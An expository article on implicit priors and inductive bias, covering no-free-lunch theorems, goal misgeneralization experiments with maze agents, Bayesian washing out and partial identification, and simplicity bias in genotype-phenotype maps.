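# Implicit priors in learning systems: preferences that come from the structure of a domain and survive more training data

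## What is an implicit prior, and when does it belong to the domain rather than the learner?

An implicit prior is a preference among possible answers that a learning system has even though nobody specified it. In statistics, a prior is the weight each possible explanation carries before the data come in, and careful statisticians state it explicitly. Many learning systems have no stated prior, yet they consistently prefer one kind of answer when their data allow several. This preference may come from how engineers built the system or from the problem itself. If it comes from the problem, quite different systems that face the same problem will tend to share it.

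No established field studies implicit priors under that name. Statistics, evolutionary biology, decision research and machine learning each have their own examples and terms. Distinguishing the learner from the domain helps separate these cases. The *learner* is the system that learns, including its architecture, starting state and training procedure. The *domain* is the task and the process that produces observations and feedback, as any learner would encounter them.

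### Choosing among hypotheses that fit

A hypothesis is a candidate rule that gives an answer for every case, including cases nobody has seen yet. Observations eliminate some hypotheses but usually leave many. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, describes learning from experience as the problem of choosing among the infinitely many patterns that fit any body of data, only some of which predict what comes next.

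A toy case makes the choice visible. Suppose that a learner sees coloured shapes one at a time, each with a label. Every red circle carries the label A, every blue square carries the label B, and nothing else ever appears. Somebody then shows the learner a red square and asks for its label under the rule that the learner has picked up. With two colours and two shapes there are four kinds of object, and so 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them. The observations fix two of the four labels, which leaves four hypotheses:

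| Hypothesis | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: red things are A | A | B | A | B |
| Shape: circles are A | A | B | B | A |
| Either: anything red or circular is A | A | B | A | A |
| Both: only red circles are A | A | B | B | B |

All four fit the data perfectly. Two of them make the red square an A and two make it a B.

A learner that works with probabilities starts with a prior, which is how strongly it favours each hypothesis before it takes the data into account, and ends with a posterior, which is how strongly it favours each one afterwards. It gets from one to the other by conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives as P_final(S) = P_initial(S | E), where E is all the new evidence and P(S | E) = P(S and E) / P(E). When labels contain no errors, this means eliminating the hypotheses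 that the evidence contradicts and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. For example, an invented prior might assign 0.30 to the colour rule, 0.10 to the shape rule, 0.05 each to "either" and "both", and 0.50 spread over the other twelve labellings. The observations eliminate those twelve, so the posterior is 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the red square is an A with probability 0.70. That figure comes from the prior, since the data include no red squares.

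Most learning systems store no such table of probabilities, so the broader term *inductive bias* is used for them. It means anything other than the observed data that leads a learner to one pattern rather than another. A learner that always prefers the shortest rule has an inductive bias, and so does one that copies the label of the most similar example it has seen.

### Why a learner without a bias cannot answer

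Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, argued in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner relying on the data alone, without bias, could not generalise at all. Such a learner admits every possible labelling as a hypothesis and favours none of those that fit the data. For every remaining hypothesis that gives an unseen case the label A, another gives it the label B and agrees with the first on every other case. In the table, "colour" and "both" differ only on the red square, and so do "either" and "shape". The remaining hypotheses therefore always split evenly on an unseen case, so the learner can only repeat the labels it has already seen.

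The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert derived in the 1990s, turns this into a statement about every learning method at once. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a simple version. There are finitely many possible cases, each with one of two labels; the training sample leaves some of them out; and a method's error is the share of *unseen* cases that it labels wrongly. Now average that error over all possible true labellings f, giving each the same weight. For every learning method M and every incomplete sample,

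average over all f of error(M, f) = 1/2.

The red square again shows why. If the learner answers by colour, it is right about both unseen kinds of object under one of the four surviving hypotheses, right about one of them under two, and wrong about both under the last. A learner that answers by shape gets the same tally, and so does one that tosses a coin and sticks to the result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reach the same tally with eight kinds of breakfast oatmeal, of which the learner has tasted six. The number of possible labellings grows quickly with the number of features. Poole and Mackworth point out in the *Limitations* section of their artificial intelligence textbook that m yes-or-no features give 2^m cases and 2^(2^m) possible labellings, and that a training set of n cases fixes only n of the 2^m labels. With ten features and 1,000 of the 1,024 cases already seen, nearly 17 million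 labellings still fit.

The result depends mostly on the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an objection from Rao and colleagues (1995) that treating all labellings as equally likely assumes a random universe, in which the past carries no information about the future and learning is impossible by definition. Unsurprisingly, every method does equally badly there. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never recommended the uniform distribution as a belief about the world and uses it as a tool for comparing methods. He adds that pointing out that the real world is not uniform does not by itself support any particular algorithm, because the departure might favour a rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, and they offer a weaker claim that needs no averaging: for any method that maps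 data alone to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well.

Either version shows that every such method has a bias, but not that all biases are equally good in practice. Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure.

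### Three places a preference can come from

If something other than the observations decides about the red square, we can ask whether it belongs to the learner or to the domain. A formula of Wolpert's partly separates the two. It expresses the expected performance of a search or learning algorithm as an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry per possible problem. One list depends only on the algorithm, and the other gives the probability of each problem, whatever the algorithm. Performance depends on how well the two lists align, so a success or failure is never due to the learner alone.

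For a preference there are three candidate sources.

An implicit prior belongs to the learner when another learner, given the same observations, would answer differently. For example, one network might happen to start with connections that respond strongly to colour, and another with connections that respond to outlines.

A preference comes from the *particular data set* when another sample from the same domain would have led to a different preference. For example, red squares may occur in the domain, but this learner saw only one, and its label was misprinted. Earlier training can have a similar effect. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), Feinman and Lake trained small image networks on categories defined by shape, and the networks learned to generalise by shape. When the categories were defined by colour, the networks developed a colour bias instead, and needed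 less data to do so, so the difference came from the training rather than the design.

The preference comes from the *domain* when it survives both a fresh sample and a change of learner. If the images in a domain let almost any system pick up colour at once but extract shape only after long training, almost any system will end up calling the red square an A.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports a version of the red-square test on real networks, and the results show how hard it can be to attribute a preference to the domain or the learner. In the training images, colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so each feature alone was enough to find the right label. In the test images, the features varied separately. Three quite different network designs, each trained from ten random starting points, almost always followed colour.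 In two of the designs, the score for every other feature fell to 33.3 per cent, which is chance with three labels. The paper concludes that the ranking depends solely on the nature of the features and not on the architecture.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the experiment supports. All three designs took in raw pixels and learned by small successive adjustments of their weights, so the cause could still be something the learners have in common. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. They used reward to train 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects it had not had to choose between before. The training objective did not constrain those choices, yet they were largely consistent, and shape tended to influence them more than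 colour did. The claim that networks prefer colour therefore holds, at best, for a given way of presenting colours and shapes to a given family of learners.

The result of an older maze experiment turned out to depend on the colour of the line used in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It generally chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the training 100 times in a simpler maze, changing only the random seed, the number that starts off the computer's random choices. Most agents still chose the gem over a red line, though several showed no preference. When the line was green instead,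 many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

The proposed explanation is that different agents learned to find the yellow line through different colour channels. A digital image stores separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red plus green. An agent that relied on the red values would get little from a green line and would head for the gem, while one that relied on the green values could still pick out the green line. On this account, some agents' apparent preference for shape was mostly an arbitrary choice of colour channel. In a version with plain black backgrounds, however, an agent's choice between green and red lines accounted for only a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

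Even this well-controlled case is hard to assign to either the domain or the learner. The seed set both the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on, so differences between agents could come from the learner, the data set, or both. The red-green-blue encoding is also hard to place. It belongs to the domain if every learner receives its images in that form, and to the learner if the designer could have converted them to something else. Encodings matter in general because, as the textbook section *Limitations* explains, a rule that is simple in one set of features can be complicated in another set that describes exactly the same cases. Muhlstein goes further and argues that no description language is simpler than the rest in any absolute sense. If so, a preference for the simplest rule doesn't determine how to treat the red square until the way of describing red squares is fixed.

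### An open question and a tilt

A default preference is the answer a learner favours when its data don't determine one. It requires an open question and something that tilts the learner towards one answer. The domain may supply the open question, the tilt, or both.

In the maze with the green line, the domain left open whether to follow colour or shape, because the two always occurred together in training. Much of the agents' preference seems to have come from the seed, and agents with different seeds disagreed. In the coloured images of Scimeca and colleagues, the domain again left the choice open, but if their reading is right, it also produced the preference, because colour was by far the easiest feature to fit.

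A domain can also tilt a learner towards one answer to a question that more data could settle. Suppose that red squares do occur and make up one object in a hundred. A sample of 100 objects will contain none with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, in which case the learner will fall back on whatever is easiest. A sample of 1,000 will contain none less than once in 20,000 times, so more data will usually settle the question, however strong the tilt was.

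So the two ingredients do different jobs. The tilt gives a preference its direction, and the open question is what lets it last.

In this sense, a preference can come from the structure of a domain and survive more training data. A million more red circles and blue squares would rule out none of the four hypotheses, and the hypotheses' relative weights provably never change for a learner that updates by conditionalization. A neural network may still drift from one rule to another if trained longer, but the added examples give it no evidence for doing so.

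Data of a different kind can help choose between the hypotheses. One correctly labelled red square eliminates two of the four and decides between colour and shape (a blue circle would then decide between the remaining two). *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a similar effect in a network that favoured a low-level visual feature over a more abstract one when both were equally present in training. When the experimenters changed the domain by planting false patterns in the low-level feature, the network began to use the abstract one too.

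### A loose term

Writers use "implicit prior" in different ways. Wolpert applies it to the assumption about the world that scientists make, mostly without noticing, when they trust whichever method predicts held-out data best. The term is more technical in a branch of statistics that reconstructs hidden quantities from indirect measurements. According to *A Computational Framework and Implementation of Implicit Priors in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2025), an implicit distribution is most commonly one that a computer can sample from but whose density has no usable formula. A prior can be implicit in this sense even if someone chose it deliberately.

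Probably the best-known use of the idea in AI safety is in *Learning the prior*, a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020). Christiano considers a network that engineers fit to past observations and then apply to a new set of questions. This, he writes, "implicitly uses a somewhat strange prior", which depends on exactly how they optimise the model. They may get the model with the smallest weights, or the one that the training algorithm reaches most easily, and neither necessarily resembles what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same observations. He regards this mismatch as a safety problem because it can make networks generalise in undesirable ways. His implicit prior is whatever preference training produces, and his wording leaves open how much of that preference comes from the network and how much from the problems it trains on.

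*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that rigorous analysis of what training favours is mostly confined to simple settings, and proposes estimating it from the training process instead. One possible clue is that the network stops changing while small changes could still lower its training error, since something else must then be counteracting the push to reduce it.

In the comments under his post, Christiano adds that networks work fine when the test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, except for failures too rare to appear in training. A learner that is given only red circles and blue squares will label them correctly whether it uses colour or shape, so an observer can't tell which it uses.

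## When does more data fail to remove a preference?

For two competing hypotheses, Bayes' rule has a form that separates the starting preference from the evidence:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

The last bracket is the prior odds, or how many times more strongly the learner favours H₁ than H₂ before seeing the evidence E. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable E is under each hypothesis. If the observations are independent given either hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply.

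Suppose a learner favours H₂ over H₁ by 99 to 1, and every observation is twice as probable under H₁ as under H₂. After six observations, the evidence favours H₁ by 2⁶ = 64 to 1, so H₂ is still ahead by 99 to 64. A seventh observation doubles 64 to 128, which puts H₁ ahead by 128 to 99. Overturning odds of a million to one would take only 20 such observations. Weaker evidence can also overturn the original 99 to 1 preference, though it would take 462 observations if each favoured H₁ by only 1.01 to 1. Statisticians call this shrinking influence of the prior *washing out*.

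If every observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many observations are added. This happens with the colour rule and the shape rule when the only objects are red circles and blue squares, because both rules predict every label with certainty.

A prior of zero also blocks learning. If P(H₁) = 0, the prior odds are zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. This block comes from the learner's prior, since the same observations could lead a learner with a prior of one in a million to favour H₁. A likelihood ratio of 1 comes from the domain, so it leaves the odds unchanged for every learner choosing between the same two hypotheses.

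### When opinions merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem on washing out in 1962. Parmigiani (2012) reproduces their interpretation of it in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*. Two people watch the same sequence of observations. They may disagree about how probable events are, but they agree about which ones have a probability above zero. Both can then be certain that after enough observations, their opinions about all events in the rest of the sequence, however far ahead, will become close and stay close.

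QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates this with a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11 per cent of the time and an optimist who expects 89 per cent. Neither rules out any probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1. After 600 simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. The largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the whole future sequence has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

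The theorem does not limit how long merging takes, and merging can be slow where one prior is close to zero. In 80 further simulations with the coin's bias drawn from the sceptic's prior, the largest gap still averaged 0.30 after 2,000 flips. Merging was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4 per cent of the time, which the optimist had thought very unlikely.

Merging can fail altogether when priors are exactly zero. In an example from QuantEcon, one person is certain that the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and another is certain of 75 per cent. Neither ever updates, so their forecasts for the next flip stay 45 percentage points apart. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition about possible events is essentially necessary for this strong kind of merging, but *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that forecasts of the near future can converge in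 many cases without it.

The theorem's guarantee also describes what the two people themselves believe. The philosopher Gordon Belot sees this as a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, he argues that such theorems require people to be fully confident that they are good at something they typically are not good at.

The theorem covers only forecasts of the observations, which is a more important limit for implicit priors. Suppose one learner gives the colour rule a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and neither expects ever to see a red square. They agree about every label to come, so their opinions have merged in Blackwell and Dubins's sense before they see any data. They still disagree about what label a red square would have, and the theorem doesn't imply that this disagreement will end.

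### What the data fix and what they leave open

Data often settle only part of a question, which statisticians call *partial identification*. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, describes it by splitting the unknowns into φ and λ. φ determines the probability of every possible observation, so enough data will reveal it. λ has no further effect on those probabilities. Any quantity that depends on λ as well as φ is at least partly unidentified, because two hypotheses can give it different values and still predict exactly the same data.

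Bayes' rule shows what happens to λ once φ is known:

P(λ | φ, data) = P(data | φ, λ) × P(λ | φ) / P(data | φ) = P(λ | φ).

The second step works because the data depend only on φ, so P(data | φ, λ) and P(data | φ) are equal and cancel. Given φ, the posterior for λ therefore equals its prior, however large the data set. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) divides a prior into a revisable part, P(φ), and an unrevisable part, P(λ | φ), for this reason.

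The learner's belief about λ can still change until φ is known exactly. Until then, it is an average of P(λ | φ) over the values of φ that still seem plausible. If the learner's prior connects λ and φ, learning about φ changes this average. Florens and Simoni (2021) also point out, in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, that data can inform an unidentified quantity if the prior makes it depend on an identified one.

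*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) lists many settings where economists encounter partial identification, including games with several equilibria and models of people who consider only some of the available options. Partial identification also arises when several reward functions would lead an agent to behave the same way, or when feedback on some options never arrives.

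### A test of unknown sensitivity

Suppose that a medical test never gives a false positive, and that unlimited testing shows that exactly 30 per cent of a population test positive. Nobody knows the test's sensitivity, which is the share of infected people that it detects. Since every positive result is correct,

prevalence × sensitivity = 0.3.

The product is φ, and sensitivity can serve as λ. If the test is perfect, 30 per cent of the population are infected, but if it misses half of all infections, 60 per cent are.

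Let the learner start with independent uniform priors, with sensitivity anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and prevalence anywhere from 0 to 1. For a given sensitivity s, the learner then expects the positive rate to fall anywhere between 0 and s with equal probability, which is a density of 1/s. When it learns that the rate is 0.3, it reweights each sensitivity by 1/s. The posterior density of sensitivity becomes 1/(s ln 2) on the range from 0.5 to 1. Prevalence p equals 0.3/s, so its density works out as 1/(p ln 2) on the range from 0.3 to 0.6. Its mean is

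∫ p × 1/(p ln 2) dp, from 0.3 to 0.6, = 0.3 / ln 2 ≈ 0.43.

The factor 1/s is the indirect learning that Florens and Simoni describe. It equals 2 for a sensitivity of 0.5 and 1 for a sensitivity of 1, so infinitely many test results favour the lower sensitivity by 2 to 1. A single observation contributed as much in the 99-to-1 example. The mean sensitivity moves only from 0.75 to 0.72. The learner would have learned more from a positive rate of 80 per cent, because any sensitivity below 0.8 would then require a prevalence above 1, which is impossible.

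More testing hardly narrows the learner's belief about prevalence. After 1,000 tests with 30 per cent positive, the standard deviation of that belief is about 0.089. As the number of tests grows without limit and the share of positives stays the same, it falls only to 0.086.

A different prior for sensitivity, however, changes the answer a good deal:

| Prior for sensitivity | Possible prevalence | Mean prevalence |
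|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.43 |
| From 0.5 to 1, rising steadily from zero at 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.38 |
| From 0.5 to 1, falling steadily to zero at 1 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Uniform from 0.8 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.375 | 0.34 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.55 |

Looking for a neutral prior doesn't solve the problem, because a learner could just as well spread its belief evenly over the possible prevalences, from 0.3 to 0.6, which would give a mean of 0.45 instead of 0.43.

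The tests measure only the product, so the domain allows any prevalence between 0.3 and 0.6. The learner's preference for one value in that range comes from its prior.

When learners have different priors, shared data can increase their disagreement. For example, one learner might believe that the sensitivity is between 0.8 and 1, and another that it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Both start with a uniform prior for prevalence, so both expect it to be 50 per cent. After the same unlimited testing, the first expects 34 per cent and the second 55 per cent. Loh and Phelan study the general case in *Rational Polarization* (2016). When the observations have fewer dimensions than the model that generates them, two Bayesians with different priors may disagree forever, and more strongly as the data accumulate.

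If we don't know a test's sensitivity, we don't know what a positive rate of 30 per cent means. Many results on the merging of beliefs assume that everyone knows how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show that even vanishingly small uncertainty about these probabilities can leave people in lasting disagreement.

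A different kind of data would determine the prevalence in the example. If researchers tested people already known to be infected, and the test detected 90 per cent of them, the prevalence would be 0.3/0.9, or about a third.

### When data seem to support an untestable assumption

Gustafson's example uses real blood tests from an HIV survey of 787 people, of whom 52 tested positive, 699 tested negative and 36 had missing results. Ignoring sampling error, the prevalence could be anywhere from 6.6 per cent, if everyone with a missing result was uninfected, to 11.2 per cent, if all of them were infected. If the results were missing at random, meaning that infected and uninfected people were equally likely to lack one, the estimate would be about 6.9 per cent.

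These data can't test whether the results went missing at random, because nobody knows what the missing results were. Gustafson still gave the assumption that they did a prior probability of 0.5, and the data raised it to 0.79 (a likelihood ratio of 3.73).

The explanation is that the priors also implied different shares of missing results. The prior without the missing-at-random assumption gave little weight to small shares, but fewer than 5 per cent of the results were missing. The survey therefore fitted the missing-at-random prior better, although it contained no information about who the missing people were. By Gustafson's formula for very large samples, an infinitely large survey with the same share missing would raise the ratio only to about 3.8. No share of missing results could bring the ratio below two thirds, so the data could never come close to refuting the assumption.

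This is the same indirect learning as in the sensitivity example, but here it is easy to mistake for a successful test. A posterior shift towards an assumption does not by itself show that the data bear on that assumption. That also depends on which part of the prior the data revised.

### Reporting the whole range

If the prior determines where an estimate falls within a range, researchers can report the range instead. Statisticians call this range the *identified set*, which contains all the values that remain possible once φ is known. In the sensitivity example, it runs from 0.3 to 0.6.

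Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, point out that a prior for the unidentified quantity does not affect the boundary of this set and only makes some areas inside it more probable than others. Because the data determine the set, prior beliefs about its boundary lose their influence in the usual way as data accumulate.

Giacomini and Kitagawa's *robust Bayesian* method keeps a single prior for φ but allows any prior for λ given φ that stays within the identified set. This produces a class of posteriors, and researchers report the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to a claim. In the sensitivity example, every posterior puts prevalence above 25 per cent. For the claim that prevalence is above 40 per cent, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The single uniform prior would have given 58 per cent,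 without showing how much that figure depends on the choice of prior.

As the sample grows, the central 90 per cent interval for prevalence under the uniform prior approaches a range of about 0.31 to 0.58. If the test is perfect, the true prevalence is 0.30, and the interval will miss it in practically every large sample. A Bayesian can accept this because the interval correctly describes the learner's beliefs, but a frequentist cannot, because frequentists judge an interval by how often it would contain the truth in repeated samples. Giacomini and Kitagawa show that a robust interval meets this frequentist standard in large samples, provided that the identified set has no gaps.

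They tried the method on a standard model of how interest-rate changes affect the economy. Economists often restrict only the direction of certain effects in such models, for example by requiring that a rate rise does not increase inflation. Under every combination of restrictions reported, the 90 per cent robust intervals included zero. When only directions were restricted, the usual Bayesian answers depended largely on the unrevisable prior. Requiring some effects to be exactly zero narrowed the range and made the choice of prior matter less. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that robust methods have since found the same dependence in other applications of these models.

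Reporting the range has drawbacks. The range still depends on assumptions about the sensitivity, and would run from 0.3 to 1 if the sensitivity could be anything above zero. It also ignores knowledge that a laboratory may have, such as good reason to think that a sensitivity near 0.9 is more likely than one near 0.5. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that a single prior and complete ambiguity can both misrepresent what a researcher knows, and propose a method between the two.

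New evidence can also widen the range of probabilities that a set of priors gives to an event. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give an example with a fair coin and an unrelated claim, which has a probability of 0.1 under one prior and 0.9 under another. The event occurs if the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or if the coin lands tails and the claim is false. Before the toss, both priors give this event a probability of one half. If the coin lands heads, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and if it lands tails they become 0.9 and 0.1. Someone who keeps both priors therefore knows in advance that the toss will replace a precise probability with a range from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever way the coin lands. Some philosophers treat this effect, called *dilation*, as a reason to reject sets of priors altogether.

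A learner that has to act also needs more than a range. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which removes the influence of the unrevisable prior. If the sensitivity example required a single estimate and the loss were the squared error, this rule would pick 0.45, the midpoint of the range. The estimate would still depend on the loss, though no longer on a prior for sensitivity. If underestimating an epidemic were more harmful than overestimating it, the same rule would pick a higher number from the same data.

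## Why are outcomes that can arise in more ways favoured?

When the data leave several answers open, a learner may favour one because there are more ways to produce it. If a process picks causes without regard to their results, the results with the most causes will occur most often.

### A machine that reads three bits

Suppose a machine reads a string of three bits (0s and 1s) from the left and prints one letter. Once it has read enough bits to choose the letter, it ignores the rest.

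| Output | Strings that produce it | Share of the eight strings | Bits the machine reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 100, 101 | 1/4 | 10 |
| C | 110 | 1/8 | 110 |
| D | 111 | 1/8 | 111 |

This rule is a *many-to-one map*, because different inputs can give the same output. If a fair coin toss sets each bit, the machine prints A half of the time and D one time in eight. One bit is enough to specify A, so the other two can take any value, which gives 2² = 4 strings (last column). D needs all three bits, so only one string produces it. An output that needs k bits has probability 2^(−k), so the outputs with the shortest descriptions are produced by the most strings.

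Unread instructions also occur in biomorphs, the branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins bred on a computer to illustrate natural selection. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, analyse a version with nine genes, each a whole number. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of lines, and the ninth sets the number of drawing stages. If the drawing stops early, some of the other genes have no effect, so many different genomes produce the same simple figure.

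### From short descriptions to probabilities

Algorithmic information theory extends this idea to all possible programs by replacing the three-bit machine with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an output x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Switching to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever x is. That number can matter for short outputs but is negligible for very complex ones.

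In the 1970s, Leonid Levin proved that a random program prints x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. This result, the *coding theorem*, requires that no valid program is the beginning of another, as with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 above.

The theorem does not apply directly to most maps in science, which are less powerful than a universal computer. There is also no general method for computing K(x). Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for ordinary maps:

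P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b), approximately.

P(x) is the probability that a random input gives x, K̃(x) is an estimate of K(x), and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on x.

The bound holds because anyone who knows the map can run it on every input, count how often each output occurs, and give the most frequent outputs the shortest codes. A standard method gives x a code of about −log₂ P(x) bits, or three bits for an output that one input in eight produces. The code and a description of the map together specify x, so K(x) can't be much larger than their combined length. If the map is simple, a very probable output must therefore be simple too.

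To estimate K(x), Dingle and colleagues write the output as a string of bits and compress it. They count the distinct patterns found by a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which is related to the methods behind zip files. Repetitive strings contain few distinct patterns. The estimate fails for strings like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which the algorithm can't distinguish from random strings.

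The constant a can be estimated from the number of outputs and the largest complexity among them, and b is often either close to zero or easy to fit from a small sample. For RNA molecules 55 letters long, a was 0.32, so ten more units of estimated complexity lower the upper bound on an output's probability by a factor of 2^3.2, or about nine.

The bound worked well for RNA folding, a model of the body's daily clock, a model of plant growth and a model of financial trading. In the clock model, half of the inputs mapped to 2 per cent of the outputs. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists further systems with this *simplicity bias*, including neural networks, whose weights serve as the inputs.

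The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far below this limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so the total probability of these outputs is limited. Complex outputs also far outnumber simple ones, so a random input may well produce a complex output even if each one is very improbable.

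When inputs are sampled at random, an outcome that more inputs produce is more likely, but it need not be simple. Dingle and colleagues demonstrated this with a map that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 table of random entries, each 1 or −1, and turns every result into a 0 or a 1. Over half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, yet an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. The table takes so many bits to describe that its accidental details determine which outputs are common. Simplicity bias appeared when they built the table by repeatedly shifting one simple row. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that researchers still don't fully understand which systems will show this bias.

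### Selection acts only on variants that appear

In evolution, the many-to-one map is part of the physical world. An organism's *genotype* is its genetic sequence, and its *phenotype* is the form that results. Mutations change the genotype, while natural selection depends on the phenotype. RNA, one of the best-studied examples, is a chain of four kinds of chemical letters that folds back on itself as the letters bind to one another. Physics and chemistry determine which pattern of bonds each sequence folds into, so the map is the same for every population of RNA molecules.

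Schaper and Louis (2014) calculated in *The arrival of the frequent* that the roughly 1.1 trillion RNA sequences of 20 letters fold into only 11,219 structures. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that the number of sequences per structure varies by 10 orders of magnitude at this length, and by an estimated 50 or more at 100 letters. Greenbury, Johnston and colleagues (2013) report in *A tractable genotype-phenotype map for the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* that the share of structures needed to cover 95 per cent of sequences falls from 47 per cent at 12 letters to 10 per cent at 20. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* also finds unequal frequencies in models of protein folding and protein assembly.

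Schaper and Louis simulated what this inequality does to a population of fixed size N. In each generation, the simulation draws N parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness. Each parent leaves one copy of its sequence, in which every letter has a small probability μ of mutating. If L is the length of the sequence and φ is the share of mutations that turn the current structure into a particular new one, the population produces about NLμφ carriers of the new structure per generation. The median wait for the first carrier is then

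T = ln 2 / (NLμφ).

This formula describes a population with many different sequences. If almost all individuals have the same sequence, adding individuals hardly shortens T. But T is still inversely proportional to φ, so a structure that mutations produce a million times less often takes about a million times longer to appear.

In one simulation, a population of 100 started from a common 20-letter structure and evolved for two billion generations. The most frequent alternatives typically appeared within about 1,000 generations. More than 42 per cent of the structures that were one mutation away never appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding all of them would take more than 10¹³ generations.

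Schaper and Louis then tested whether frequency could outweigh fitness in a population of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 12 letters long. Two structures were fitter than the starting one, and no single mutation could turn either of these two into the other. Mutations produced the first about 45 times as often as the second (φ was 0.067 against 0.0015). The first was 0.2 per cent fitter than the starting structure, and the second was at least that much fitter. The first was much more likely to become *fixed* (take over the whole population), even when the second was much fitter. Schaper and Louis call this the "arrival of the frequent".

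Selection can't correct this bias because it acts only on variants that appear. Martin and colleagues ran a similar competition between two biomorphs, in which mutations produced the fitter one only about 2 per cent as often as the other. Making it fitter could not make it appear any sooner, so at every fitness value tested, it was unlikely to appear even once before a variant became fixed.

Fitness does matter once a variant exists. A lone mutant can die out by chance, and one with a small advantage s takes over with a probability of approximately 2s. When mutations are rare, a variant's chance of taking over first is therefore roughly proportional to φ × s. By this rule, the rare RNA structure would need 45 times the frequent structure's advantage for an even chance. Fitness can help only up to a limit, because no variant can take over with a probability above 1. If the frequent variant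 has a 10 per cent advantage, it has about a one in five chance of taking over each time it appears. A rival that appears less than a fifth as often will usually lose, however fit it is.

The frequent variant can do even better than this rule suggests. When nearly the whole population carries one sequence, and a single mutation of it produces the frequent structure, the same mutant may arise many times in quick succession, with another chance to spread each time.

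An evolving population compares only the variants it contains, so selection cannot favour a rare structure, however fit, until a mutation produces it. A Bayesian learner does not have this problem, because it considers every hypothesis with a prior above zero.

### Symmetry in protein complexes

Many proteins work in complexes of several units bound together, and these complexes are often symmetric. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) examined 34,287 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. They measured the complexity of each by the number of different binding surfaces it needs. Symmetric complexes need few because they use the same surfaces repeatedly. Among complexes of six units, the most common arrangements were simple and highly symmetric.

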